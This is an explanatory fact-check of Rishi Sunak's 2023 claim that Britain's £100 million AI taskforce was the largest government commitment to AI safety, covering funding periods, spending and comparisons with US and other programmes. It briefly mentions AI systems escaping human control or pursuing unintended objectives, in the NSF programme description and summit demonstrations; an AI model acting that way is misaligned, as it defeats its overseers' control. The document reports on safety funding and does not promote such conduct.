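# Rishi Sunak's claim that Britain's £100 million AI taskforce was the most any government had put into AI safety

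## What Sunak and his government said

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Prime Minister, said his government was putting more money into AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, than any other government. The money was £100 million for a new expert body, the Foundation Model Taskforce. The claim is defensible if it refers to money pledged, since no other government appears to have promised as much by that date to a single body studying the dangers of the most capable AI models. It is probably false if "AI safety" includes all work on making AI systems reliable and fair, which American agencies had funded for years, and it is false if it refers to money already spent.

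### The Taskforce

Sunak's government first mentioned the Taskforce in March 2023, in an update of its foreign and defence strategy. It announced the £100 million figure on 24 April in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt …*. A foundation model is an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of data and can be used for many different tasks; the government gave ChatGPT and Google Bard as examples. Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's vaccines during the pandemic, and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Its stated purposes included public services and economic growth as well as safety. Ministers wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but they did not compare their spending with that of other governments.

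On 18 June, the government appointed Ian Hogarth as the Taskforce's first chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and co-written an annual report on the state of AI. In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised him the "agility and delegated authority" of the vaccine unit. Hogarth said AI safety had until then been "under-resourced". Neither he nor the ministers ranked Britain against other countries in the announcement, although Sunak had done so six days earlier.

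The Taskforce was an ordinary part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), despite the talk of a start-up inside government. In the Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that DSIT's most senior civil servant would be accountable for the money and that the Taskforce's spending would appear in the department's annual accounts. He also wrote that when he arrived in June, the department employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, a doctoral student who had paused his studies to join.

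That report, of 7 September, also announced the new name. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and Hogarth said the change reflected the risks such models might pose, with cyberattacks and biological weapons as his main examples. The second change came on 2 November, as the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park ended. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), still chaired by Hogarth. (AISI has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025.) Only the safety research and testing moved into the Institute. The Taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed in DSIT.

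### The comparison, June 2023 to February 2024

Sunak seems to have first made the comparison publicly on 12 June 2023, when he opened London Tech Week, an annual industry event. Safety research came first in his three-part plan for AI, followed by international cooperation and the use of AI in public services. He said that with £100 million for the Taskforce, "we're dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government" (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023).

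In a tweet that day, reproduced by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog (2023), Sunak instead wrote of "more funding to AI safety than any other country in the world". Read strictly, a country's funding could include money from its companies and charities, which would make the claim much harder to defend, given the size of the American AI firms. Sunak presumably meant governments both times, but he and his ministers used "country" or "nation" in the later versions. The press release that went out with the speech, the UK government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* (2023), contains the £100 million but no ranking.

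A day later, the venture-capital podcast 20VC published an interview with the Prime Minister under a title that reworded the claim. *UK Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak on Investing More in AI Safety Research* (2023) continues "Than Any Other Country in the World". "Dedicating" had become "investing", and "AI safety" had become the narrower "AI safety research". The episode notes also changed the currency, describing "$100M" as the largest government funding in the world, when £100 million was worth about $125 million.

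In September Hogarth, who ran the Taskforce, made the comparison himself. TIME's profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023) attributed to him the claim that the £100 million was the largest investment "by any state into the field of AI safety". He also told the magazine that the Taskforce was the most significant effort by any nation-state to tackle AI safety, a judgement about importance that would hold even if another government had a bigger budget. Twelve days after the profile appeared, ministers reported to Parliament on the Taskforce in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), which included the £100 million figure but not the comparison.

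Sunak repeated the claim on 26 October at the Royal Society in London, a week before the summit. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said "we've already invested £100m in a new taskforce", which was "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". He concluded from this that Britain was "doing far more than other countries to keep you safe". The size of a budget cannot support that conclusion, especially when the taskforce had been working for only four months.

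The UK government made the claim most formally in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper it laid before Parliament in November. The introduction describes the Taskforce as the first state body for the safety of *advanced* AI, "investing more than any other nation". Near the end, the paper drops the word "advanced" and describes Britain as "providing more funding for AI safety than any other country". The second claim is broader because it compares Britain with other countries on everything that might be called AI safety, not just on work concerning the most powerful systems, where other governments were doing little in 2023.

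Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, made the comparison three times on the morning of 13 December, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). When Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether the government would bring forward a law on AI, she said no and added, "What we are doing is investing more than any other nation in AI safety." When he pressed her about timing, she said Britain had chosen to "invest more money than any other country in the world" on AI safety. Later, answering another MP about the approach in Europe and America, she said that "we have invested more than any other nation in this agenda". In the first two answers, she offered the spending in place of legislation. None of the MPs who spoke next asked what the ranking was based on; Clark returned to the missing bill, and Rebecca Long Bailey moved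 on to the Institute's management team. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, quoted the first of Donelan's three statements.

The last version of the claim dates from 6 February 2024, when the government published its response to the consultation on its March 2023 white paper, a set of proposals for regulating AI. The response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), says that the UK "is investing more in AI safety than any other country".

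A reader could easily mistake two other sums in these documents for the Taskforce's £100 million and take them as evidence for the ranking. In his October speech, Sunak also announced "a further £100m" for using AI to develop medical treatments. In the February response, in the sentence directly after the comparison, the government announces "over £100 million" for AI innovation and regulators' technical skills.

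### From "dedicating" to "spent"

The government accurately described the taskforce's funding as a commitment, meaning money it said it would provide, rather than as spending, meaning money it had paid out. In June 2023 Sunak spoke of "dedicating" funds, and the government said it had "committed" them when it announced Hogarth's appointment. In its September statement to Parliament, the government said it had "announced" them.

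Sunak's wording in October, "already invested", was different. Politicians use "invest" both for setting money aside and for paying it out, so the sentence is not plainly false, but "already" suggests that the money had been paid out. The November policy paper committed the UK government to continuing "the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding" as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the Institute still needed it. That financial year began in April 2024, so at least part of the Taskforce's funding seems to have been for a year that had not started when Sunak spoke. Ministers later varied the tense, using "providing" in November, both "investing" and "have invested" in December, and "investing" again in February.

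From the start, journalists were imprecise about whether the money had been spent or only promised. Engadget headlined its report on the April announcement *The UK will spend £100 million to develop its own 'sovereign' AI*, which put the spending in the future and did not compare it with other governments'. In June the New Statesman reported Sunak as saying that the government "had invested" the £100 million, four months before he used those words in his Royal Society speech. Techzine's *British PM kicks off London Tech Week with AI safety project* (2023) quoted his tweet correctly, but opened by saying that the government "has invested record sums" in AI regulation and responsible AI. Sunak had used the phrase "record sums" in his London Tech Week speech, but about computing power and quantum technology.

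The popular version of the claim, that Britain had "spent" more on AI safety than any other country, is a short step from there. Neither Sunak nor Donelan used that verb for the Taskforce's money in any of the statements above. This is a stronger claim than Sunak made in June, and checking it requires accounts rather than just the announcement of a pledge. Sunak's first verb, or "committed", would be a safer choice.

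### What "AI safety" meant

Sunak did not define AI safety in either speech, and its meaning had been in doubt since the Taskforce was announced in April. *The UK government has recently made some big investments in AI*, a post about the announcement on an effective altruism forum, admits that its author did not yet know what the government meant by "safety". Part of the effective altruism movement gives high priority to catastrophic risk from AI.

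People use "AI safety" in two senses. The narrow sense covers research and testing on severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or operators losing control of a model. The broad sense covers all work on making AI systems reliable, robust, explainable, fair and private, which US agencies usually call trustworthy AI. For example, a study of why a medical image classifier fails on scans from a new hospital is AI safety only in the broad sense.

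Hogarth described the Taskforce's work mostly in narrow terms, but the formal definition of AI safety that the government published in November is broad. It covers "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, and includes physical, psychological, social and economic harms. Under that definition, a foreign research grant on bias in hiring software counts as AI safety funding, so a fair comparison has to include it. The government's definition of frontier AI is easier to apply, although the models it covers change over time. The glossary to the government's February 2024 response describes frontier models as those that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day.

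If "AI safety" is read narrowly, Britain had few rivals in 2023, but only the part of the £100 million that went to that kind of work should count. If it is read broadly, more of the Taskforce's money qualifies, but so does a great deal of American research. The government could not fairly count its own money broadly and everyone else's narrowly, and without a published calculation, readers cannot tell whether it did.

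### No published source

Ministers do not appear to have published such a calculation. Neither of Sunak's speeches gives a source for the comparison. The November policy paper includes eight definitions but no figures for any other country. The February response has footnotes throughout, including one for the quotation from Sunak in the sentence just before the comparison, but none for the comparison itself. Officials may have had unpublished figures, but no public version specifies which governments they looked at, over what period, or which programmes they counted, all of which a reader would need to check the claim.

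No fact-checking organisation appears to have tested the claim either. The nearest the press came to scrutinising it was in the New Statesman, whose writer compared Sunak's talk of "cutting-edge safety research" with the April press release and noted that the emphasis there had been "less on safety and more on building AI models to spur economic growth". That is an objection to calling the £100 million safety money at all, and it would apply even if no other government had funded AI safety.

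## What the £100 million was for, and how much was spent

The New Statesman had good grounds for its objection. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government's press release of April 2023, said the Taskforce would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". Procurement means public bodies buying AI tools, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capability in foundation models, and hoped for quicker diagnoses in hospitals and more time for teachers to teach. Seven weeks later, Sunak counted the whole sum as funding for AI safety.

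### From adoption to safety

The April announcement mentioned safety, mostly as a means to adoption. Ministers wrote that the Taskforce would work on the safety and reliability of foundation models to support public trust in them and "drive their adoption". Donelan gave safety more weight than her colleagues did, saying that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in making such systems safe and reliable, and that this was "exactly what this taskforce will prioritise". Her quotation is the best evidence that Sunak did not invent the safety purpose in June, although it is in some tension with the release's only sentence about what the Taskforce would buy, which concerns infrastructure and procurement.

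A month later, on 24 May, the DSIT minister Paul Scully (2023) was still emphasising capability. In a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, he described the £100 million as start-up funding for a taskforce "responsible for accelerating the UK's capability" in new types of AI. Sunak made his comparison with other governments nineteen days later.

Even after Sunak had described the £100 million as safety funding, the government also gave it other purposes. When it appointed Hogarth on 18 June, it said that safety research would be "a key focus" in the months before the summit. In the same release, it said it had committed the £100 million to "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of cutting-edge AI and to making such systems safer and more reliable. Chloe Smith, then Technology Secretary, spoke of delivering growth and future-proofing the economy.

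A broad definition of AI safety, which Sunak's defenders could invoke because hospitals need models that work reliably, would cover some of the April plan but not the procurement. If a hospital had used Taskforce money to buy a system that drafts letters to patients, testing whether the system invents medical facts would count as safety work, but the licence fee would not. If American or French hospitals bought similar software, nobody would add the cost to their governments' AI safety budgets.

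### What happened to the adoption work

The Frontier AI Taskforce's progress reports are almost entirely about safety. In the first, from September 2023, the Taskforce described its mission as building a research team to evaluate risks from the most advanced models, and Hogarth reported on recruitment, outside partners and computing. The closest link to adoption was the appointment of Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, to the advisory board. Hogarth chose her partly because she could speak about uses of frontier AI in front-line services. He did not mention any pilots.

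Twelve days later, ministers described the same body differently in a written statement on the UK Parliament website. They said the £100 million was to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI", and they gave the Taskforce's teams the jobs of developing safety research, strengthening Britain's AI capability and helping to "deliver public sector use cases". Adoption was therefore still an official purpose of the £100 million in September, three months after Sunak had called all of it safety money.

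The six months that ministers had allowed for the first pilots ended on 24 October. Six days later, the Frontier AI Taskforce published its second progress report, which said it had tripled the capacity of its research team and now had 11 partner organisations. It had also prepared demonstrations for the summit on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Like the first report, the second did not mention pilots in public services. Other DSIT officials may have run some, so the omission does not show that the government dropped them, but Hogarth's team was evidently working on something else.

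The government made the division formal in November, when it turned the Taskforce into AISI. In *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, a report for the trade publication Civil Service World, Markson (2023) described the jobs that stayed in DSIT as "core functions" of the Taskforce. In its policy paper on AISI, the government did not break down the £100 million between those functions and the safety research. It counted the full "initial £100 million investment" towards Britain's lead in AI safety funding, a few paragraphs after explaining that two of the Taskforce's three jobs would not move to AISI.

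DSIT's memorandum to Parliament on its 2024–25 budget slightly strengthens Sunak's case (DSIT, 2024). It lists contributions to AISI from several other departments and describes them as support for Sunak's plan to "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI", a phrase taken nearly word for word from the title of the April 2023 press release. At least some of the money that ministers had announced for building and adopting AI therefore went to a body that tests AI for dangers. Sunak's description was premature in June 2023 but became more accurate as the Taskforce changed. No breakdown of the spending has been published, so it is impossible to say how much of the £100 million eventually went to safety work.

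### How many years the money covered

In April 2023, ministers did not say what period the £100 million covered, calling it only "initial start-up funding". The later November policy paper mentions funding for 2024–25, the Taskforce's second financial year, and DSIT's later memorandum includes the transfers from other departments for the April announcement among the changes to its 2024–25 budget. The £100 million therefore seems to have covered at least the two years from April 2023 to March 2025.

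Sunak compared a total with no stated period against the spending of other governments, most of which set research budgets a year at a time. Spread evenly, £100 million is £50 million a year over two years, or £20 million a year over five. Britain would therefore be well ahead of a government that gave its own AI safety body £30 million a year if the money covered two years, but behind it if the money covered five. Two years fits the documents better than one or five, so about £50 million a year is a reasonable estimate, though DSIT could have planned a small first year and a larger second one.

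Some of the £100 million came from transfers out of other departments' budgets, so not all of it was extra money for the government as a whole. This does little to weaken Sunak's claim, which was about how much Britain was putting into AI safety. The source of the money would matter only if those departments had already planned to spend it on AI safety.

### How much had been paid out

When Sunak first made the claim, on 12 June 2023, the Taskforce must have spent almost none of the money. The government had announced the funding only seven weeks earlier, and the Taskforce had no chair and hardly any research staff.

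When Sunak said in his Royal Society speech on 26 October that the government had "already invested" the £100 million, the Taskforce had staff, partners and some contracts. The government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2023), lists one of them, a four-week research consultancy contract that began on 24 July and was worth £164,700. The Taskforce would have needed about 600 contracts of that size to spend £100 million. This is only one example, and the Taskforce may have signed much larger contracts, but it gives an idea of the scale of a new office's first purchases. A month before the speech, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose (2023), still described the £100 million in *Artificial Intelligence*, another written parliamentary answer, as "start-up funding" that the government had announced in April.

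Neither of the Taskforce's 2023 progress reports includes a spending total. DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) includes the Taskforce's spending, but its summary of expenditure divides £13.1 billion among broad headings, none of which is the Taskforce or AISI. The spending most likely falls under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", because the department put contributions to AISI there in its budget for the following year. DSIT spent £226.7 million under that heading, which also covers cyber security and digital infrastructure, so the figure gives little indication of how much the Taskforce spent.

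Staff numbers allow a rough check on spending. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) said in its fourth progress report that it had hired more than 30 technical researchers. At £200,000 each for a full year, they would have cost about £6 million. That is a generous estimate for a public body whose chair admitted that "we can't compete on compensation", and most of the researchers had not been there for a full year. The Taskforce also had to pay civil servants, and its spending on outside partners and computing could have been far higher than its spending on researchers. Still, it is hard to see how it could have spent most of the £100 million by March 2024 without making some very large purchases.

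A department can also spend less than it announced. DSIT later gave back £539 million of its capital budget for 2024–25, in part because several programmes needed less than it had expected. One was the AI Research Resource, a network of supercomputers for researchers. The Taskforce may have spent a larger share of its money, but the case shows why an announcement is poor evidence of spending, even when the government is sincere.

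So the £100 million had not been spent by June 2023, almost certainly had not been spent by October, and it is doubtful that it had been by March 2024. An exact figure for any of these dates would require a more detailed breakdown than the headings in DSIT's summary.

### Sums that are easy to confuse with it

The government announced several other large sums for AI at around the same time, and some of them were also for £100 million.

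| Sum | Announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | The Taskforce |
| About £900 million | 2023 Budget | An "exascale" supercomputer and the AI Research Resource |
| £100 million | October 2023 | AI in healthcare |
| Over £100 million | February 2024 | AI innovation and regulators' technical skills |

The £900 million for computing is the easiest sum to confune with the Taskforce's £100 million, because ministers mentioned both in the April press release and said the Taskforce would help ensure the computing money was well invested. They said the £100 million came "on top of" the £900 million. In November 2023 the UK government also described the AI Research Resource as an expanding £300 million network. The £900 million was partly for the same resource, so adding the two figures would probably count some money twice.

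The government built the AI Research Resource for AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety. A little of the computing money could arguably count as AI safety funding, since AISI has priority access to the machines and its researchers need them to study large models. But anyone who counted it for Britain would also have to count public supercomputers in other countries, and Britain would not obviously have spent the most.

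The healthcare money is even less relevant to the claim. DSIT described it in its 2023–24 accounts as part of more than £1 billion for the life sciences. The February 2024 sum is harder to exclude, because helping regulators to understand AI is safety work in the broad sense. But it came eight months after Sunak first made his claim, so he cannot have been counting it.

### AISI's budget since 2023

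Sunak's government conditionally promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, without saying what the annual amount was. If it was about £50 million, the promise was worth about £250 million over the five years from April 2025 to March 2030, far more than the £100 million in Sunak's claim. But he could not bind his successors to the promise, and his party lost power in July 2024.

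The Labour government that followed kept funding the Institute, apparently at a similar or slightly higher level. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, an article on the government's 2025 plans for departmental budgets, DSIT's settlement included £240 million for the Institute, as part of £2 billion for a wider plan to develop and use AI. That is £60 million a year if it covers the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, as the government's settlement for research and development does, or £80 million a year if it covers three.

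The most recent official annual figure, £66 million per financial year, lies between those two and comes from the AI Security Institute's website. The page is undated, but it links to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in 2025–26, so the figure is fairly current. The Institute also advertises more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. The computing is not part of its budget, and the grants may or may not be.

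This money is much easier to classify than the original £100 million, because the Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, researches ways to keep them under control, and runs no public-service pilots. DSIT (2026) reported in July that the Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. The Institute now receives each year about two-thirds of the amount Sunak announced for the Taskforce's entire start-up.

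## Whether another government had put in more

In June 2023, no other government was known to have matched Britain's funding for AI safety in the narrow sense, but a single American science agency may already have been spending more on AI safety in the broad sense. The Taskforce's budget was about $125 million, or roughly $62 million a year if it covered two years.

### Work on the most capable models

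The nearest American equivalent was a grant programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the university research in the United States. NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February, three and a half months before Sunak's London Tech Week speech. It offered $20 million over two financial years, in grants of up to $1.5 million, for research into ways of guaranteeing that systems that learn from data would stay safe in conditions nobody had tested them in. One of the failures it listed was a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what people mean by losing control of AI.

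Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. The American government therefore probably provided about $15 million of the $20 million, roughly an eighth of what Sunak promised.

The programme was also only partly about the most capable models. In October 2023 NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, for 11 projects. Most concerned machines such as robots, self-driving cars and power systems. A Harvard project on the safety of generative AI was closer to the work of Hogarth's team, as was one at UCLA and the University of Illinois on checking the output of systems that generate sequences.

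The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank briefing, lists Singapore's grant of S$50 million (US$37 million) in 2022 to set up the Digital Trust Centre, which later served as the country's AI safety institute. The Digital Trust Centre had a wider remit than AI safety, and its grant came before the release of ChatGPT, so little of the money can have been meant for studying frontier models. Even the whole grant was less than a third of the British sum.

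None of the other bodies in the briefing could have rivalled the taskforce in June 2023. The American and Japanese institutes got their leaders in February 2024, the European Union's AI Office and the French centre followed later that year, and Canada's money came from its 2024 budget.

So no other government had publicly committed a comparable sum. Counting the whole £100 million as safety money would be generous, since the Taskforce had other jobs. But even if only a third of it went to safety research, Britain would still have committed more than Singapore's entire grant and well over twice the American government's share of the NSF programme.

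### The $140 million announcement

The US government had announced a larger sum for AI research five weeks before Sunak's speech. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (4 May 2023) said that NSF would put $140 million into seven new AI research institutes, about $15 million more than the Taskforce's budget. It described the money as an investment in "responsible" AI research and said the institutes would pursue ethical and trustworthy advances.

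Most of the money for the seven institutes can't usefully be counted as spending on AI safety. NSF listed only one of them, TRAILS, under trustworthy AI. TRAILS is led by the University of Maryland and studies public participation in AI and how to govern it. Another institute was to improve estimates of the carbon in farms and forests, and a third was to screen children for speech and language difficulties. The cybersecurity institute was to use AI to defend computer networks, not to make AI itself safe.

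The money was also spread over more years. According to TRAILS's *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, each institute would get up to $20 million over five years. The seven institutes together would therefore receive about $28 million a year, less than half the Taskforce's likely rate, and TRAILS would receive about $4 million a year.

However, the announcement shows a weakness in Sunak's method, which was to count the whole £100 million as safety funding. If President Biden had counted the whole $140 million the same way, he could have claimed the larger sum.

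### NSF's ordinary research grants

Most American funding for AI safety in the broad sense went to individual research projects, so it was less visible than either programme. NSF did not publish a total for this work. *Trust Issues*, a 2023 study by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, estimated one from the agency's grant records.

The Federation searched the records of NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research, for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 grants for each financial year from 2018 to 2022. The researchers drew 100 at random from each year and sorted all 500 by hand, based on their titles and abstracts. They set aside the grants that were not about AI and gave each of the others a main purpose: making AI more capable, applying AI to another field, or one of four kinds of trustworthy AI research. The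 four kinds were interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy.

In a typical year, 10–15% of the AI grant money went to projects whose main purpose was trustworthy AI. Robustness and safety received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. The Federation also put NSF's total funding for AI research at nearly $800 million a year, with about $20 million of that going to programmes specifically for trustworthy AI.

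Applying the shares to the total gives a rough annual figure:

- 10–15% of $800 million is $80–120 million for trustworthy AI as a whole.
- 6% of $800 million is $48 million for robustness and safety.

On this estimate, NSF alone was spending more each year on trustworthy AI than the Taskforce's $62 million. At the top of the range, it spent almost as much in one year as Sunak had promised for the Taskforce's entire start-up. If only robustness and safety are compared, Britain's figure is slightly higher than NSF's, but only if all the Taskforce's money counts as funding for them.

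The calculation applies shares from one directorate to the whole agency's $800 million. If NSF's other directorates mostly paid for people to use AI in fields such as biology, the true share for the agency would be lower. The samples were also small. Each set of 100 grants included some unrelated to AI, so a category with 6% of the money might contain only a handful of projects.

Sorting the projects also required judgement. A project to make a model both more accurate and easier to interpret could reasonably go under either heading, and when the Federation included projects with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim, the share rose to about 18%. The study gives the growth in privacy research as 0.1% to about 5% in its summary, but as under 1% to over 6% in its findings. The Federation warned that its figures were neither exact nor conclusive.

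Still, the estimate would have to be much too high for the broad version of Sunak's claim to be true. NSF would match the Taskforce's annual rate if about 8% of its AI money went to trustworthy AI, which is below the bottom of the Federation's range. A complete comparison would also include the work on trustworthy AI funded by Britain's research councils. But Sunak based his claim on the £100 million, and it would be surprising if Britain's ordinary research grants exceeded those of the much larger American system.

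### Defence research

The American military had also been paying for AI safety in the broad sense, through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Two of its budget books, DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019) and DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), give annual amounts for three relevant programmes, in millions of dollars:

| Programme | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (requested) |
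|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 17.45 | 18.83 | 26.05 |
| Assured Autonomy | 15.70 | 17.52 | 25.55 |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | – | 6.10 | 17.24 |
| Total | 33.15 | 42.45 | 68.84 |

Explainable AI was a four-year programme, begun in 2017, to build systems that could explain their conclusions in terms users could understand. Researchers in Assured Autonomy looked for ways to guarantee that vehicles and other machines controlled by machine learning would behave safely in uncertain surroundings. GARD researchers developed defences against attempts to trick AI systems, such as altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit.

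The three programmes come to about $144 million over three years, which is more than the Taskforce's £100 million, although the 2020 amounts are what DARPA requested and it may have received less. DARPA did not describe all of this work as "AI safety", but in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) it presented GARD as a response to an "acute safety challenge". NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme expressly excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so GARD was outside its scope.

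These figures are better evidence of what the United States had already spent than of what it was spending in June 2023. Explainable AI ended in 2021, and GARD was near its end by 2023. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD's final year, 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster ‘critical’ defense technologies* puts DARPA's request for AI in 2023 much higher, at $412 million, but that covers AI in general, and most of it could have been for making military systems more capable.

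### One announcement against many grants

Sunak's defenders could say it is unfair to compare the Taskforce with hundreds of separate grants. He spoke of "dedicating" money to AI safety, and setting up a body for that purpose fits that word better than funding miscellaneous computer science does. No American official had decided to spend $100 million a year on trustworthy AI; the Federation's researchers got that figure by going through abstracts and adding up the grants they found.

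This is a reasonable defence of a narrower claim. NSF gave programmes specifically for trustworthy AI only about $20 million a year, a third of the Taskforce's likely rate. DARPA's programmes were also dedicated, and their combined budget request in 2020 was higher than the Taskforce's rate, but the two largest had begun several years before Sunak spoke and at least one of them had ended. If the comparison covers only dedicated programmes running in June 2023, Britain may well have been ahead even in the broad sense. Settling that would require DARPA's 2023 budget for each programme.

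But Sunak compared Britain's "funding" for AI safety with that of every other government, not the size of single programmes. Funding for AI safety in the broad sense includes ordinary research grants. The Taskforce was also less focused on safety than this defence requires. To use the defence, a writer would need to make the narrower claim that the £100 million was the largest known government commitment to a single body for the safety of advanced AI.

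### The European Union and China

US spending alone makes the broad claim doubtful, so the figures for other governments matter mainly for the exact ranking. The European Union and China both fund a great deal of AI research, some of it on reliability and trust. The sum usually given for the EU, €46.5 million, dates from 2024 and pays for its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law as well as testing models. Research grants would have to come from the EU's separate science budgets, so this sum doesn't show how much the EU spends on such research.

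China is the larger uncertainty, because the international comparisons of safety institutes leave it out. A Chinese programme on the dangers of advanced models could have gone unnoticed abroad, as could secret work by any country's defence or intelligence agencies. For that reason, it is safer to call Britain's commitment the largest *known* one, although another programme as large as the Taskforce seems unlikely, because few governments were funding such work at the time.

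### Comparisons since 2023

Other governments set up safety institutes after the Bletchley Park summit, and several writers have since ranked their budgets. These rankings cannot show whether Sunak was right in June 2023, but they do show how far Britain was ahead once other governments had started. The Centre for Future Generations collected most of the figures:

| Body | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
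| UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million | Probably two years |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million | 2024–25 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Not specified |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Not specified |

Ranking these amounts directly compares one year's budget with funding for several years. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) used them to argue that the American institute was short of money. Its headline is true of the totals, but Canada's C$50 million over five years is about US$7 million a year, less than the American budget. The Center assumed that the EU's money would also last five years, which makes it about €9 million a year, close to the American figure. It acknowledged that the American institute would rise to "middling at best" on an annual basis, a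 much weaker complaint than the headline's.

Britain still ranks first either way, but one description of its funding could mislead. The Centre for Future Generations wrote in its key findings that Britain had "£100 million secured until 2030". Taken literally, this would mean about £14 million a year from 2023, less than twice the American budget. Later, the briefing correctly separates the initial £100 million from the promise of further annual funding.

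The best-known comparison also uses mismatched periods. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) says the British institute had "around 10 times the budget" of its American counterpart, but it compares the £100 million with roughly one year of American funding. At about $62 million a year, the British institute had around six times as much. That is still a large lead, but only over one small institute, and the article does not cover spending by NSF and DARPA.

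Britain's institute probably still has the largest budget of any such institute in 2026. It receives £66 million a year, and the American institute would have needed to raise its 2024–25 budget about eightfold to match that. The comparison with the EU is less certain, because its €46.5 million may have been meant to cover less than five years. The foreign figures are about two years old, so claiming that Britain leads today would require current ones.

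## Whether the Taskforce followed effective-altruist priorities

Some critics were less concerned with the size of the Taskforce's budget than with who was directing it, and accused it of taking its priorities from the effective altruism (EA) movement. People in the Taskforce did have ties to the movement, but looser ones than the critics implied. The critics also said its agenda favoured extreme future risks over present harms. It did lean heavily towards severe risks, though Hogarth put the nearer ones first. Nobody has shown that the ties to EA caused the agenda.

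### Why some effective altruists put AI first

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how money or time can do the most good. Many of them support cheap health programmes in poor countries. Others try to prevent human extinction, usually arguing from expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. A project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, even counting only the 8 billion people alive today. Longtermists also count everyone who might be born in the far future. If there were 8 trillion such people, the project would save another 8 million lives in expectation, more than almost any hospital could. Some effective altruists rank AI among the top priorities because they expect future systems to exceed human abilities and think nobody yet knows how to control them.

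The argument depends on the one-in-a-million probability, which nobody can measure. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, point out that such probabilities are experts' personal judgements, unlike the odds of a coin toss. They also object that the calculation leaves out rights and dignity. If the assumed future population is large enough, no harm to people alive now can outweigh it. And they think longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, such as abuses of rights that weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against a serious threat.

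### Ties to the movement

In October 2023 The Citizens, a non-profit journalism group, published an investigation into the Taskforce's members and identified two people with substantial ties to effective altruism. Byline Times published a shorter version, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had led a team at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, he worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens cited Open Philanthropy's disclosure page for these connections. Karnofsky later advised the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano co-founded and whose testing team became one of the Taskforce's partners.

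The Citizens listed five grants to David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, from bodies linked to effective altruism. They total $2.34 million, of which $1.25 million came from Open Philanthropy. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the money, but the list does not establish that. Grants to academics usually go to a university and pay for students and equipment.

Both men had smaller roles than the investigation suggested. The Citizens called Christiano "an integral part" of the Taskforce, but he was one of seven advisers. Three of the others were national security officials: the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser, and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The investigation mentioned none of them. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, Krueger was to help plan its research in the run-up to the summit,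 but Yarin Gal of Oxford was the research director.

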